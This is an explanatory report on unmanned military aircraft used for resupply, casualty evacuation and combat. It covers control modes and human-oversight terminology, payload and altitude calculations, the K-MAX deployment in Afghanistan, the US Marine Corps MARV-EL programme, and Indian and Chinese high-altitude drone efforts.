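# Unmanned Military Aircraft for Resupply, Rescue and Combat, and the Human Oversight Each Role Needs

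## Unmanned aircraft, their roles and the people responsible for them

An unmanned aircraft flies with no pilot on board. A person may control it by radio, onboard software may control it, or the two may share control. Some can carry passengers. Armed forces have long used these aircraft for reconnaissance and attack, and they now also use or test them to supply posts that are difficult or dangerous for trucks and crewed helicopters to reach.

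Suppose a platoon is on a mountain ridge or small island with no road, where weather or enemy fire can keep helicopters away for days. Every other night, an unmanned aircraft brings water, food, batteries and ammunition and returns empty. Then a rockfall injures one of the soldiers. The aircraft is on the pad and can lift his weight, and nothing else will come before morning. May the platoon commander put him in it? A record of fifty safe water deliveries settles only part of the question, because whoever approved the supply run did not have to consider how the flight would affect a person. *Ukrainian forces evacuate injured soldier from front-line position by drone* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes a real case in which a soldier spent nearly 500 days at a position his comrades supplied by drone, then was evacuated by drone after a severe injury.

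### One supply flight under three kinds of control

Suppose the post lies 30 kilometres up a valley from the depot and needs 80 kilograms of water and batteries.

Under remote control, a pilot at the depot flies the aircraft by hand while watching a camera picture, and she makes every decision about turning and landing. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, uses the term "remotely operated platform" for a craft under the active control of an operator who is not on it. Remote control depends on the radio or satellite connection between the aircraft and the person in charge of it. If that connection fails, which is called a lost link, the aircraft has no pilot. Mountains can cause a lost link by blocking radio signals.

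In automatic flight, a planner enters the route, heights and landing point beforehand, and the autopilot follows them, correcting for wind. If soldiers stack crates on the pad after the route was entered, the aircraft lands on the crates unless the planner wrote a rule for a blocked pad or somebody stops it. Emergency rules are automatic too. A rule such as "If the link stays down for thirty seconds, climb and return to the depot" takes effect without human action, but a human chose the response in advance, and a tester can check it by cutting the link.

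Autonomy is the aircraft's ability to choose among actions in flight without a human command for each one. A supervisor replaces the pilot, tasking and monitoring the aircraft and intervening if necessary, but not flying it by hand. The supervisor enters the destination, a deadline and the areas to avoid. The software plans a route, steers the aircraft around a bank of cloud, detects the crates and picks a flat patch forty metres away. Autonomy is useful at a post where things change by the hour because the software can choose a landing spot that nobody specified beforehand. This also makes autonomy harder to approve, since testers cannot list every landing spot and have to sample situations and estimate how often the software chooses badly.

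Most real aircraft will combine automatic, autonomous and remotely controlled operation. One flight can be automatic in the cruise, autonomous over the pad and under remote control once the supervisor takes over. The label "autonomous aircraft" is nearly useless until somebody states which decisions it refers to, and sellers have little reason to be exact. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that weapons contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win the contract.

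Optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a pilot on board, and unmanned versions of existing helicopters also make it harder to tell which aircraft are ready to carry passengers. Shephard Media's *How uncrewed rotary platforms are shaping approaches to contested logistics* gives the example of the MQ-72C, which Airbus is developing for a US Marine Corps resupply demonstration. An aircraft derived from a passenger-carrying helicopter looks ready for passengers, whether or not its unmanned version has been shown to be.

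### In, on and out of the loop

A separate set of terms describes how much control a person has over an action, whether a person or a machine chose it. A human is "in the loop" if a person approves each action before it happens, "on the loop" if the aircraft acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the aircraft acts and nobody can stop it. The terms apply to individual decisions, and what they mean in practice depends on the decision.

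| Decision | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The aircraft proposes a detour and waits for the supervisor to accept it | The aircraft takes the detour; the supervisor sees it on a map and can reverse it | The aircraft takes the detour behind a ridge, with no radio link |
| Landing | The supervisor confirms the spot before the descent | The aircraft descends; the supervisor can order it to climb away | The aircraft picks a spot and lands with nobody watching |
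| Weapon release | An operator selects the target and approves the attack | The system selects and attacks a target; an operator can break off the attack | The system selects and attacks a target, and nobody can break it off |

One aircraft can have a different level of human oversight for each task. An armed version of the supply aircraft might navigate with the human out of the loop because the valley blocks radio, land with a human on the loop because a soldier at the post holds a tablet with an abort button, and release weapons only with a human in the loop.

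Human operators can also control a drone's flight closely but have no control over its choice of target, so knowing that a human is flying a drone is not enough to establish who or what selects the target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to the investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and software on board then picked the object to hit, which investigators believed was a set of propane tanks.

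The Department of Defense has its own categories for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once active, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous systems and "on the loop" to what the Department calls operator-supervised autonomous systems, which let an operator step in and end an engagement.

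The "loop" terms do not match the directive's categories exactly, and this can mislead an approver in two ways. The Department counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, so a person may approve the target of a semi-autonomous weapon but have no control over it after launch. The directive also counts an operator-supervised weapon as autonomous, so a programme office cannot take its weapon out of that category by writing "human on the loop" in its application.

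The supervisor must also be able to intervene in time. The Department's definition requires that the operator can stop the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If an abort command takes four seconds to reach the aircraft, it arrives too late to prevent a decision that takes two. A supervisor also cannot intervene when the communications link is lost, even if the manual still gives him that role.

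Procedure can require more human control than the hardware needs. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission by themselves, and the American company markets them as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort, which would put a person in the loop. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product and deserves some caution. If it is right, the level of control on such a drone depends partly on orders and settings, and a unit could presumably loosen it without changing the airframe. An approval that names only the aircraft type would not reflect that change.

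Outlook India notes that "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are not universally agreed legal classifications, and officials use the terms freely. A Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, 2026). In the strict sense that cannot be right, since the Department defines weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input and sets out a procedure for approving them.

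The formal standards are no more precise. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, compares this wording with "appropriate human oversight" in British policy, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles for military AI, and "meaningful human control" in a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. Nobody can tell from these phrases who should be able to override a landing with an injured person on board.

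The weapons categories do not apply to a plain supply flight. Outlook India reports the International Committee of the Red Cross's position that a system which uses AI only for navigation does not necessarily count as an autonomous weapon, and the Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms from its directive, however autonomous they are. If the same aircraft is armed, it may come under the directive even if its flight software is unchanged. The definitions here come from the January 2023 edition. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to the Secretary of Defense, wrote that the president ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026, and Just Security reports a 90-day deadline, so anyone who relies on the wording for an approval should check which edition is in force.

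### Four loads, and whom an error harms

An unmanned aircraft used for military transport can carry cargo, troops, a casualty or weapons. All four pose some risk to people under the flight path, but who else could be harmed depends on the load.

When an unmanned aircraft fails to deliver cargo, the people harmed most are the soldiers who needed it. Losing one crate of water only wastes money, but a platoon that loses ten in a row can lose its post. The aircraft can also injure the people unloading it, and a crash is more dangerous to anyone nearby if the cargo is ammunition or fuel.

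Troops on board bear the physical risk. They cannot take over the controls, and as soldiers under orders they may have had little choice about boarding. Even a perfect landing can put a squad among the enemy if it is on the wrong side of a river.

A casualty is at even greater risk, because he may be unable to brace himself, call for help or walk away from a bad landing. A twenty-minute detour or a cold cabin would only annoy a healthy passenger but can kill a casualty. Jalopnik's *Ukraine Evacuates Wounded Soldier Via Giant Drone* (2026) notes that with no crew there is no medic, so the patient has to be able to survive the flight as he is.

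When an unmanned aircraft carries weapons, the people in danger are civilians and friendly troops near the target, who have no part in the flight and no warning of it. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. An aircraft can cause an unintended engagement while flying faultlessly, so a good flight safety record is poor evidence that it is safe to arm.

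Whether a flight rule is sensible depends on what the aircraft carries. Suppose an aircraft lands on the nearest open ground whenever it loses its link. The rule is sensible for an aircraft carrying water, because at worst the aircraft is lost. If it is carrying a squad, the same rule may strand eight people in hostile country. A casualty may bleed to death where the aircraft lands, and an armed aircraft leaves live munitions there for whoever finds them first.

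### Names for missions that carry people

Casualty evacuation means moving a wounded person by any available vehicle, with or without medical care on the way. The U.S. Army's 2021 revision of its casualty evacuation manual added Army watercraft and considerations for buses and trains. Medical evacuation means moving the person in a dedicated medical vehicle with care on the way. If the injured man on the ridge leaves in the supply aircraft, that is casualty evacuation, regardless of how good the aircraft is or how urgently a doctor wants to see him.

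Manufacturers are trying to bring casualty transport by drone closer to medical evacuation. Elisabeth Gosselin-Malo (2024), in *Unmanned systems seen as future of battlefield casualty evacuation*, reported that the British company BAE Systems was designing a stretcher pod for its T-650 cargo drone. A spokesperson promised "more than logistical movement of a casualty", with attention to protection and care in transit. BAE then had a full-sized concept with a dummy in it, but no date for a prototype. A flight with such a pod would count as medical evacuation only if the pod provided real care and the force had set the aircraft aside for medical work.

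Insertion means delivering troops to a place in or near hostile territory, and extraction means collecting them from it. Personnel recovery means finding and bringing back people who are isolated in hostile or remote territory, such as the crew of a downed aircraft. In an extraction, planners normally know who is waiting, where and when, and they may have studied the landing site for days. Recovery can begin with a search. The person may be moving, hiding or hurt, and the enemy may be looking for them too. Success in extraction therefore does not show that an aircraft can find a missing person. The categories also overlap. For example, a downed pilot with a broken leg needs personnel recovery and casualty evacuation on the same flight.

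### The people who decide

The tasking authority is the commander entitled to order the mission and accept its risk. For the ridge mission, this might be a battalion commander, who decides that delivering a night's water is worth the risk of losing an aircraft. The supervisor carries out the task and watches the flight. The usual term in American documents is "operator", which also covers someone who flies the aircraft by hand.

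The airworthiness authority issues the airworthiness approval, a formal finding that an aircraft is safe to fly in a stated configuration and for a stated use. The approval applies only to that configuration and use, so a finding that covers 80 kilograms of boxes in a cargo net does not cover a man of the same weight on a stretcher.

A medical officer judges whether a patient can tolerate a given flight and whether waiting would be worse. The airworthiness authority judges whether the aircraft is safe, and neither can decide for the other. The manufacturer knows the design limits and holds much of the test data, but it also wants to sell aircraft, so its figures need checking by someone with no interest in the sale. A platoon commander on the scene with an injured man and an available aircraft has none of these roles unless a superior has delegated one to him.

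### No fixed order of roles

Role extension is approval for an existing aircraft to carry a new kind of load or fly a new kind of mission. Some aircraft have moved roughly in order from cargo to people to weapons, with each approval building on one for a milder role, but this order is not a general rule. Gosselin-Malo reports that the British Army used a T-400 cargo drone to carry a mannequin representing an injured person in one of a series of trials that began in 2022.

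Other aircraft appear to have moved from attack to rescue. Defence24's *Ukrainians evacuated a wounded soldier using a heavy drone* (2026) describes the six-rotor drone in the airlift that Ukrainian forces announced in October 2026 as "originally a bomber". But *UAV Ayudag-6 của Ukraine mở hướng sơ tán thương binh* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, says it began as a carrier of cargo and ammunition. Both could be partly right, since a drone that can carry mortar bombs to a trench needs only fairly modest changes to drop them on a target.

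Whichever account is correct, an approver cannot assume that an aircraft's earlier job was gentler, or that evidence from it carries over. A bomber's release gear is designed to drop its load on command. Before a person hangs from the same aircraft, someone has to find that gear and lock or remove it.

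## Setting up resupply by unmanned aircraft in remote terrain

Unmanned transport aircraft have mostly flown supplies, so anyone who wants to use one for a new kind of load will probably cite its supply record as evidence. The value of that record depends on what the aircraft carried, how far and how high it flew, where it set the load down and who was trying to stop it. A planner setting up a supply run has to settle the same points, and each answer rules out some aircraft. Nearly all the available aircraft are a poor fit for the ridge post described earlier, which lies 30 kilometres up a valley and needs 80 kilograms every other night.

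### Load and distance

Cargo competes with fuel or batteries for the same lift, so a payload figure is of little use without the distance the aircraft can carry that payload. Combat radius is how far an aircraft can carry its load and still return to base. "Range" sometimes means the same thing, but it sometimes means the total distance the aircraft can fly before its energy runs out, which is about twice as far. If a planner mistakes a total range of 18 kilometres for a combat radius and sends the aircraft to a site 18 kilometres away, it won't have enough energy to return.

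Official figures differ for the US Marine Corps' small cargo drone, the Tactical Resupply Unmanned Aircraft System (TRUAS). The drone is battery-powered and weighs 125 pounds (57 kg), and Survice Engineering builds it as the TRV-150C. Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) buys aircraft for the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its *Unmanned Logistics Systems* describes TRUAS as having a payload of up to 120 pounds (54 kg) and a combat radius of nine kilometres, but the specifications on the same page give 12 kilometres. When the Marine Corps demonstrated the drone in March 2023, it gave a maximum payload of 150 pounds (68 kg) and a range of nine miles (14.5 km). Perhaps 150 pounds is the most the airframe can lift and 120 pounds is what it carries over the full distance. Somebody may also have confused nine miles with nine kilometres. Until a unit has its own test data, it should plan on 54 kilograms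 and nine kilometres.

By those figures, TRUAS cannot reach the ridge. The planner could open a second depot 21 kilometres up the valley, but soldiers would have to travel by road to stock and guard it, which the drone was supposed to prevent.

Smaller drones have even shorter ranges. Soaring (2026), a Californian manufacturer, announced that two of its M25 drones had carried up to 25 pounds (11 kg) on a 10-kilometre round trip, five kilometres each way, in a field exercise with the US Army's 44th Medical Brigade. The company says that soldiers with no drone experience became proficient within four days and needed about 13 minutes from set-up to launch, and that the drones kept medical supplies moving when ground routes were closed. It also says the exercise compared drones with ground delivery on response time and manpower, but the announcement does not give the results of that comparison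 or the number of flights or failures. The one officer quoted explains why such exercises matter but does not comment on the M25's performance, so an approver should ask the brigade for its own report.

The middleweight aircraft that the Marines ordered in 2026 must carry at least 1,300 pounds (590 kg) to a radius of 100 nautical miles (185 km). One flight could bring the ridge post two weeks of supplies, but all of them would be lost if the flight failed. Losing one small drone would deprive a unit of only one night's water. For a post with little in reserve, several small loads may be better even if each kilogram costs more to deliver.

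### Altitude, cold and wind

A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air downwards. Thin air has less mass in each cubic metre, so the rotor has to push it faster to get the same lift, and this takes more power. For an ideal rotor in a hover,

P = T^(3/2) / √(2ρA)

where P is the power, T the thrust, ρ the air density and A the area the rotors sweep. If P and A stay fixed, T varies with the cube root of ρ.

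A drone that can just hover at a total weight of 150 kilograms at sea level, including 100 kilograms of airframe and battery, can carry 50 kilograms of cargo. The density of standard air falls from 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre at sea level to 0.736 at 5,000 metres. The maximum weight at which the drone can hover varies with the cube root of air density, so it falls by a factor of 0.844, to about 127 kilograms. Thrust falls by only 16 per cent, but the airframe and battery still weigh 100 kilograms, so the whole loss comes out of the cargo, which drops to about 27 kilograms. Delivering 100 kilograms to a post therefore takes two flights at sea level and four at 5,000 metres.

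The table extends the sum to the heights that the Indian Army uses in its requirements for supply drones.

| Height of the pad | Air density relative to sea level | Greatest hover weight | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 100% | 150 kg | 50 kg |
| 6,000 ft (1,830 m) | 84% | 141 kg | 41 kg |
| 12,000 ft (3,660 m) | 69% | 133 kg | 33 kg |
| 16,400 ft (5,000 m) | 60% | 127 kg | 27 kg |
| 19,000 ft (5,790 m) | 55% | 123 kg | 23 kg |

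These figures are best cases, because a drone at its greatest hover weight has no spare thrust to climb or hold steady in a gust. If the approver requires thrust 10 per cent above the weight, the drone can carry 36 kilograms of cargo at sea level and 15 at 5,000 metres. The rule also assumes that the motors deliver the same power at every altitude. Electric motors roughly can, if they stay cool and the rotors can turn faster. Turbine and piston engines need air to burn fuel and lose power as it thins, so a helicopter can lose more lift than the table shows.

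An Indian product almost matches the example. Indian Defense News' *BEL Unveils Vahaan‑50 Heavy‑Lift Drone For High‑Altitude Military Resupply* describes a four-rotor drone from the state-owned company Bharat Electronics. Its 50-kilogram payload is about 33 per cent of its maximum take-off weight, which is therefore near 150 kilograms. The article gives a service ceiling of 5,000 metres and credits the drone with lifting the full payload in Himalayan conditions. Lifting that load at 5,000 metres is possible only if the motors have about 29 per cent more power than they need to hover at the same weight at sea level, which would be enough to hover at 178 kilograms there. Manufacturers often state the best payload and the best ceiling without having reached both on one flight, so the buyer should ask at what altitude the drone lifted 50 kilograms and whether it then flew its stated 10 kilometres.

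Cold air is denser, so at −30°C the drone in the example would lift about 29 kilograms at 5,000 metres instead of 27. But lithium-ion cells deliver less energy and less peak power in the cold, and this loss outweighs the gain in lift. If the cold reduces usable energy by a quarter, a 12-kilometre radius shrinks to nine. Crews can keep batteries warm at the depot, but at the post the drone may sit in the snow while soldiers unload it, with only a half-empty battery for the flight home. A quick turnaround therefore matters more at the post.

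A headwind on the way out uses more energy than a tailwind saves on the way back. TRUAS cruises at 50 knots, so it flies nine kilometres out and nine back in a little under 12 minutes in still air. Against a 25-knot headwind, the outward leg alone takes that long. The return takes under four minutes, but the round trip is still a third longer than in calm air. Mountains add gusts and sinking air on the sheltered side of a ridge, and countering them takes thrust that a fully loaded drone at altitude does not have. Cold, wind and thin air tend to occur together, so testing each separately, with a warm battery or on a still day, will overstate the aircraft's performance.

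### The landing site and the radio link

In mountains, the radio link is often worst in the last minute of the approach, when the supervisor most wants it, because a ridge can block the signal as the aircraft descends to a post behind it. The planner can put a relay on high ground, use a satellite link or give a soldier at the post a handheld controller. The K-MAX, the Marines' first unmanned cargo helicopter, had both line-of-sight and satellite links, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. A relay needs batteries and protection, and a satellite antenna adds weight. If none of these options is practical, the aircraft has to finish the delivery without its supervisor, and someone must decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

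The planner then has to choose between landing and releasing the load from the air. A helicopter with a cargo hook can hover over a slope or a small yard, lower the load and leave. The ground does not have to support the aircraft's weight, but someone at the post has to keep people clear of the swinging load. TRUAS can do either. NAVAIR lists automated launch, waypoint navigation, automated landing and payload drop among its functions.

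Landing requires flatter ground, and larger aircraft may bring cargo-handling problems. The Bell 505 team in the Marines' middleweight programme plans for troops to load cargo with standard pallet jacks and forklifts, which depots have. Six tired soldiers at a ridge post without that equipment would have to unload 590 kilograms by hand while the helicopter stood on their only flat ground. A planner who chose the larger aircraft for its range may have to go back to the smaller one or request delivery by cargo hook.

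The delivery method also limits how much can be concluded from an aircraft's resupply record about its ability to carry people. An aircraft that has delivered a thousand loads by hook has hovered reliably over outposts but may never have landed at one. Troops can perhaps ride a hoist, but a squad or a stretcher patient will normally need the aircraft to land.

### Threat: the K-MAX in Afghanistan

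The Marines first wanted an unmanned cargo helicopter because insurgents in Helmand were mining supply routes and attacking convoys. In 2010 the Marine Corps issued an urgent request for an alternative. Lockheed Martin and Kaman Aerospace converted the K-MAX, a commercial helicopter used in logging, construction and firefighting, and fielded it within 11 months of the contract award. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Unmanned helicopter makes first delivery for Marines* records the first combat delivery, on 17 December 2011, when a K-MAX took about 3,500 pounds (1,590 kg) of food and supplies from Camp Dwyer to Combat Outpost Payne in an hour and a half.

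In NAVAIR's *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*, the best official account of the first six months, the detachment reported that two aircraft flew 485 sorties and 525 flight hours between December 2011 and May 2012, carrying up to 4,500 pounds (2,040 kg) on a mission. An announcement reprinted in Defaiya's *US Marine Corps to Deploy K-MAX UAS* (2012) gives the total cargo for those sorties as more than 1.6 million pounds (roughly 730 tonnes). That averages about 3,300 pounds a sortie, nearly three-quarters of the maximum.

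Figures for the whole deployment come from the manufacturer. When the aircraft returned, Lockheed Martin (2014) claimed more than 4.5 million pounds of cargo and "thousands" of missions. A year later, Lockheed Martin (2015) gave the same weight but put the missions at more than 1,900, which is probably a better count. Press counts from the middle of the deployment are hard to reconcile. Helicopters Magazine reported more than 1,000 missions and 3.2 million pounds after 16 months, which would be about April 2013, while the *Directory* gives just over 600 missions by early that year. Some of these sources may count a night's work as one mission, while others count each flight. An approver who needs a flight count to calculate a failure rate should start from the 485 sorties, which have dates, hours and an official source, and ask for the logs behind the other figures.

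The detachment's officer in charge, Major Kyle O'Connor, said the K-MAX was fully mission capable 90 per cent of the time. He attributed half of the remaining downtime to weather and half to maintenance and scheduling. The 90 per cent figure measures how often an aircraft was ready to fly, not how often aircraft were lost. One of the two aircraft crashed in June 2013, which interrupted operations for several months.

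The aircraft's record also covers narrower conditions than "proven in combat" suggests. The aircraft flew only at night. It carried its loads on a sling, so the flights provide little evidence about unmanned landings at outposts. A pilot had to climb in to start it and shut it down. At first this was also done between sorties, and each turnaround took 20 minutes. The time fell to six or seven minutes after the detachment received permission to hover while crews hooked up the cargo. O'Connor's list of difficulties included the need to get flight clearances for changes to the original plan, the safety zones around the aircraft, and the lack of a remote shutdown switch.

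The K-MAX worked within those limits. Helicopters Magazine describes an outpost where the road was too dangerous for a convoy and Taliban fighters were too numerous for a crewed helicopter. The K-MAX brought in ammunition and returned twice with more. Because nobody was on board, a commander could reasonably accept a risk of losing the aircraft that would have been unacceptable with a crew, but that reasoning would not apply if the aircraft carried anyone.

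The aircraft did not yet have a long safety record when O'Connor proposed, in the same debriefing, to extend its role. He recommended one standard aircraft with exchangeable equipment: a camera for reconnaissance, a hook for cargo, fuel pods for distance, and missiles or rockets for strikes. He argued that this would save money, because one type needs only one supply chain and one training course. Lockheed Martin later used the K-MAX in a casualty evacuation demonstration.

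Much of this may not carry over to a war against a state. The main threats to the K-MAX were mines, rifles and rockets. A modern army can also jam radio and satellite-navigation signals by drowning them in noise, or spoof them by sending false signals that lead the aircraft to the wrong place. Spoofing is particularly bad for a drone with an automatic return rule, because the drone will fly to wherever the false signal indicates the depot is. Near Earth Autonomy and Bharat Electronics both advertise navigation without satellite signals. An approver should look for a test under jamming on a route as long as the real one, because the error in a navigation unit that tracks only the aircraft's own movement grows with every minute of flight.

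### Choosing a class of aircraft

The planner can then choose between a small electric drone, a medium-sized helicopter and an aircraft as heavy as the K-MAX. Only the small class is in regular service with the Marines. NAVAIR's *Tactical Resupply UAS ready for the fleet* (2023) announced initial operational capability for TRUAS on 27 October 2023, with the first six production systems at a logistics battalion in Hawaii. This status means that a first unit has the people, training and equipment to deploy, but it doesn't show how the drone performs in combat. Defence Blog's *US Marine Corps buys more TRV-150C cargo drones* reports an order for 31 more for $9.8 million, with work due to finish in April 2026. That month, the U.S. Navy's *Marines conduct cargo UAS shipboard testing* (2026) described tests on an amphibious transport ship, a step towards carrying supplies between ships and from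 ship to shore.

The US Marine Corps is still choosing a battlefield cargo drone. Peck (2026) reports in *Defense contractors to demo cargo drones for US Marine Corps* that contractors will show their candidates in Huntsville, Alabama, early in 2027.

The US Army is at an earlier stage with the Joint Tactical Autonomous Aerial Resupply System (JTAARS). *Army Awards Initial Delivery of Joint Tactical Autonomous Aerial Resupply Systems* (Harrison, 2025) explains that the system is meant to supply small units that are far apart and move often, and to spare soldiers and convoys the journey. Survice won the contract for the first systems, a Combat Aviation Brigade is to assess them, and the Army planned further deliveries in fiscal year 2026. Harrison gives no payload, range or quantity. Planners should wait for the Army's figures rather than substitute those for TRUAS, which Survice also makes.

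### The middleweight programme and its payload figures

The Marines' middleweight programme is called MARV-EL, for Medium Aerial Resupply Vehicle – Expeditionary Logistics. It is meant to supply dispersed Marines when threat, terrain, weather or more urgent work makes trucks and crewed aircraft unavailable. Reports on it give payloads from 300 to 2,500 pounds, and most of the discrepancy arises because the figures come from different competitions.

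NAVAIR ran a first contest between Kaman's Kargo and an aircraft from Leidos and Elroy Air. Both flew at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in July 2024. NAVAIR's *PMA-263 completes performance evaluation for medium aerial resupply* (2024) gave the goal as carrying 300 pounds or more over about 50 nautical miles. Rosenberg's *NAVAIR to recompete MARV-EL unmanned logistics rotorcraft contest* gave it as up to 600 pounds over 25 nautical miles. The two figures seem to describe the same aircraft carrying a lighter load farther or a heavier load a shorter distance, though neither source confirms this.

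Neither contestant met the requirements, and NAVAIR started a second round, called Increment 2, for a much larger aircraft. Govly's *Award for Prototype Unmanned Aerial Resupply Vehicle for Expeditionary Logistics* (2025), a copy of the official notice, specifies a payload between 1,300 and 2,500 pounds (590 to 1,130 kg), a combat radius of 100 nautical miles, and autonomous delivery in response to requests from a handheld device.

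Two teams won awards in 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and Robinson Unmanned Secure U.S. Marine Corps Contract* (2026) announced a $15.5 million award to its subsidiary Sikorsky, which will put its Matrix flight software into an unmanned version of the Robinson R66 light helicopter. An operator enters the mission on a tablet, and the software plans the flight and guides the aircraft. Near Earth Autonomy (2026) leads the other team, which will fit its Captain software to the Bell 505. The company did not announce the value of its award, but McDonald, in *USMC MARV-EL programme taps two companies for Increment 2*, found budget documents that suggest it is $13.54 million.

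| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 300 lb or more, about 50 nautical miles | Goal of the first contest, from NAVAIR |
| Up to 600 lb, 25 nautical miles | Goal of the first contest, from Rosenberg |
| 1,300–2,500 lb, 100-nautical-mile radius | Requirement for Increment 2 |
| 1,300 lb, 100-nautical-mile radius | The minimum that Near Earth's Bell 505 must meet |
| 1,300 lb, no distance given | Most that the unmanned R66 carries inside |
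| 1,500 lb | Useful load of the unmanned R66, which has to include its fuel |

The table lists only goals and design figures, and neither team has reported a flight that met the requirement. Bell (2026) expects the 505 to exceed the minimum but doesn't say by how much. Near Earth commits only to meeting the minimum and presents anything beyond that as part of its proposal.

The R66 figures need the most care. Robinson Helicopter's *R66 TURBINETRUCK* lists up to 1,300 pounds inside and a cargo hook with no stated limit, so on paper the aircraft just reaches the bottom of the required range. FlightGlobal reports a useful load, meaning everything the aircraft can lift beyond its empty weight, of 1,500 pounds. The crewed R66 has a useful load of 1,420 pounds because it also carries a cockpit and manual controls. Useful load includes fuel, so 1,300 pounds of cargo leaves 200 pounds of fuel, or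 about 30 US gallons, which is probably too little to fly 100 nautical miles out and back. Robinson's chief executive, David Smith, told FlightGlobal that he expects to save more weight, and the company may also raise the permitted take-off weight. Until a test shows the aircraft delivering 1,300 pounds at the full radius with a fuel reserve, the planner should treat the cargo and distance figures as separate claims.

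Smith's plan to save weight may leave the unmanned R66 less fit for passengers than the crewed original, which matters to anyone who later wants to carry people in it. He pointed out that the crewed R66 had to meet the safety margins of piloted civil flying, and he sees room to cut the weight those margins added. Robinson describes the cargo version as a machine for "non-human missions", but it shares an engine, blades and other moving parts with a helicopter that carries passengers every day. Johnson (2026), in *Autonomous 505 & R66 Turbinetruck selected for USMC MARV-EL resupply program*, also notes that the crewed versions of both MARV-EL aircraft are finalists for a US Army pilot-training programme.

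Smith hopes to fly the aircraft in 2027. Near Earth's 36-month programme runs to about spring 2029, and the company uses the same software framework in the Army's RUC-60, an optionally piloted Black Hawk. A planner who has to supply a post this winter cannot use either system.

Rosenberg reports that Greg Skinner, NAVAIR's programme manager, said the system architecture and autonomy had worked satisfactorily in the failed first contest but the airframes had not. The trouble was in lifting a load and carrying it far enough, not in the software, which approvers tend to worry about most.

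### India's requests for high-altitude drones

The altitude table matters most along India's disputed borders with China and Pakistan. India keeps tens of thousands of troops there, many at posts that depend on porters, mules and helicopters. Its army already flies a small number of supply drones in these areas and wants far more.

Outlook India reports that the Ministry of Defence issued a request for information on 570 drones in December 2022, some for heights up to 12,000 feet and some for greater heights. A later fast-track tender invited firms to bid to supply 363 drones, 200 for medium altitudes and 163 for high altitudes. The ministry made another enquiry in 2025 and issued a request for information on 2,715 drones in 2026. A request for information asks what industry could supply without committing the ministry to buy anything. These were all separate requests, so adding the figures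 would not give the number of drones ordered.

The 2026 request divides the drones into three altitude bands: up to 6,000 feet, 6,000 to 12,000 feet, and 12,000 to 20,000 feet. According to The New Indian Express, drones for the highest band must be able to take off from 19,000 feet. The table above shows why the division makes sense. A drone built for the foothills would lose more than half its cargo capacity at 19,000 feet, and one built for the highest band would have a much more powerful motor than it needs in the foothills. The Vahaan-50, with its ceiling of 5,000 metres (about 16,400 feet), could not serve the highest pads.

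All versions must work between −30°C and 50°C and land on unprepared ground. They must carry their payload at least 10 to 20 kilometres one way, depending on the band, and be operated by a crew of two or three. The army wants fully autonomous, manual and return-home modes, with obstacle detection, a day camera and a thermal camera for night. Neither news report lists the decisions that "fully autonomous" covers, so a bidder might offer a drone that only follows stored waypoints.

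After India and Pakistan used drones against each other in their 2025 conflict, Operation Sindoor, the Indian army now requires protection against jamming and spoofing. The drones must use India's own NavIC satellites as well as the American GPS and Russian GLONASS. They must also carry an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's movement without any outside signal. This unit is especially important under attack because a nearby jammer may block signals from several satellite systems at once. The army also wants identification equipment so that its own air defences do not shoot the drones down.

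Each airframe must survive at least 1,000 landings over at least seven years. A drone that flies to the ridge post every other night lands about 365 times a year, counting its returns to the depot. At that rate it would reach 1,000 landings in under three years, so a unit that relies on the seven-year figure will run short of drones.

The army intends to hold field trials in India before it picks the lowest bidder. Those trials will be the first test of whether any product can meet the high band while carrying a useful load. Until then, the 2,715 figure should not be treated as evidence.

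### China's plateau flights

On the other side of the same mountains, the best-documented Chinese cargo flight was civil. In January 2026 the FP-985 "Taurus", a large fixed-wing drone, carried butter tea and yak dairy products more than 1,100 kilometres from Nyingchi in Tibet to Beichuan in Sichuan. People's Daily Online's *China's large drone completes pioneering plateau logistics flight* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, calls it the country's first logistics validation flight for a large drone on the plateau. The drone has a payload capacity of more than two tonnes and a ferry range of over 2,000 kilometres, but ferry range normally means a flight without cargo, and Xinhua did not give the cargo's weight. The flight therefore showed that the drone could fly the route, but not that it could carry two tonnes over it.

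This kind of aircraft also does a different job from the others here because it needs an airfield, though the manufacturer claims a simple one will do. It could stock a depot at the foot of the valley, but an aircraft with rotors would still have to carry the supplies up to the ridge.

China is also building places to develop such aircraft. Tibetan Review (2026), drawing on Xinhua and the South China Morning Post, reports that a test base for uncrewed equipment opened in September 2025 in Ngari, in western Tibet on the border with India. A research centre for plateau drones followed at Tibet University in July 2026. Its stated purposes include border patrols, remote supply delivery, land surveying and environmental protection. Military interest is plausible, because border patrol is a security task and a drone that can supply a weather station can also supply a border post. However, these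 stated purposes do not show whether the People's Liberation Army has flown cargo on such drones.

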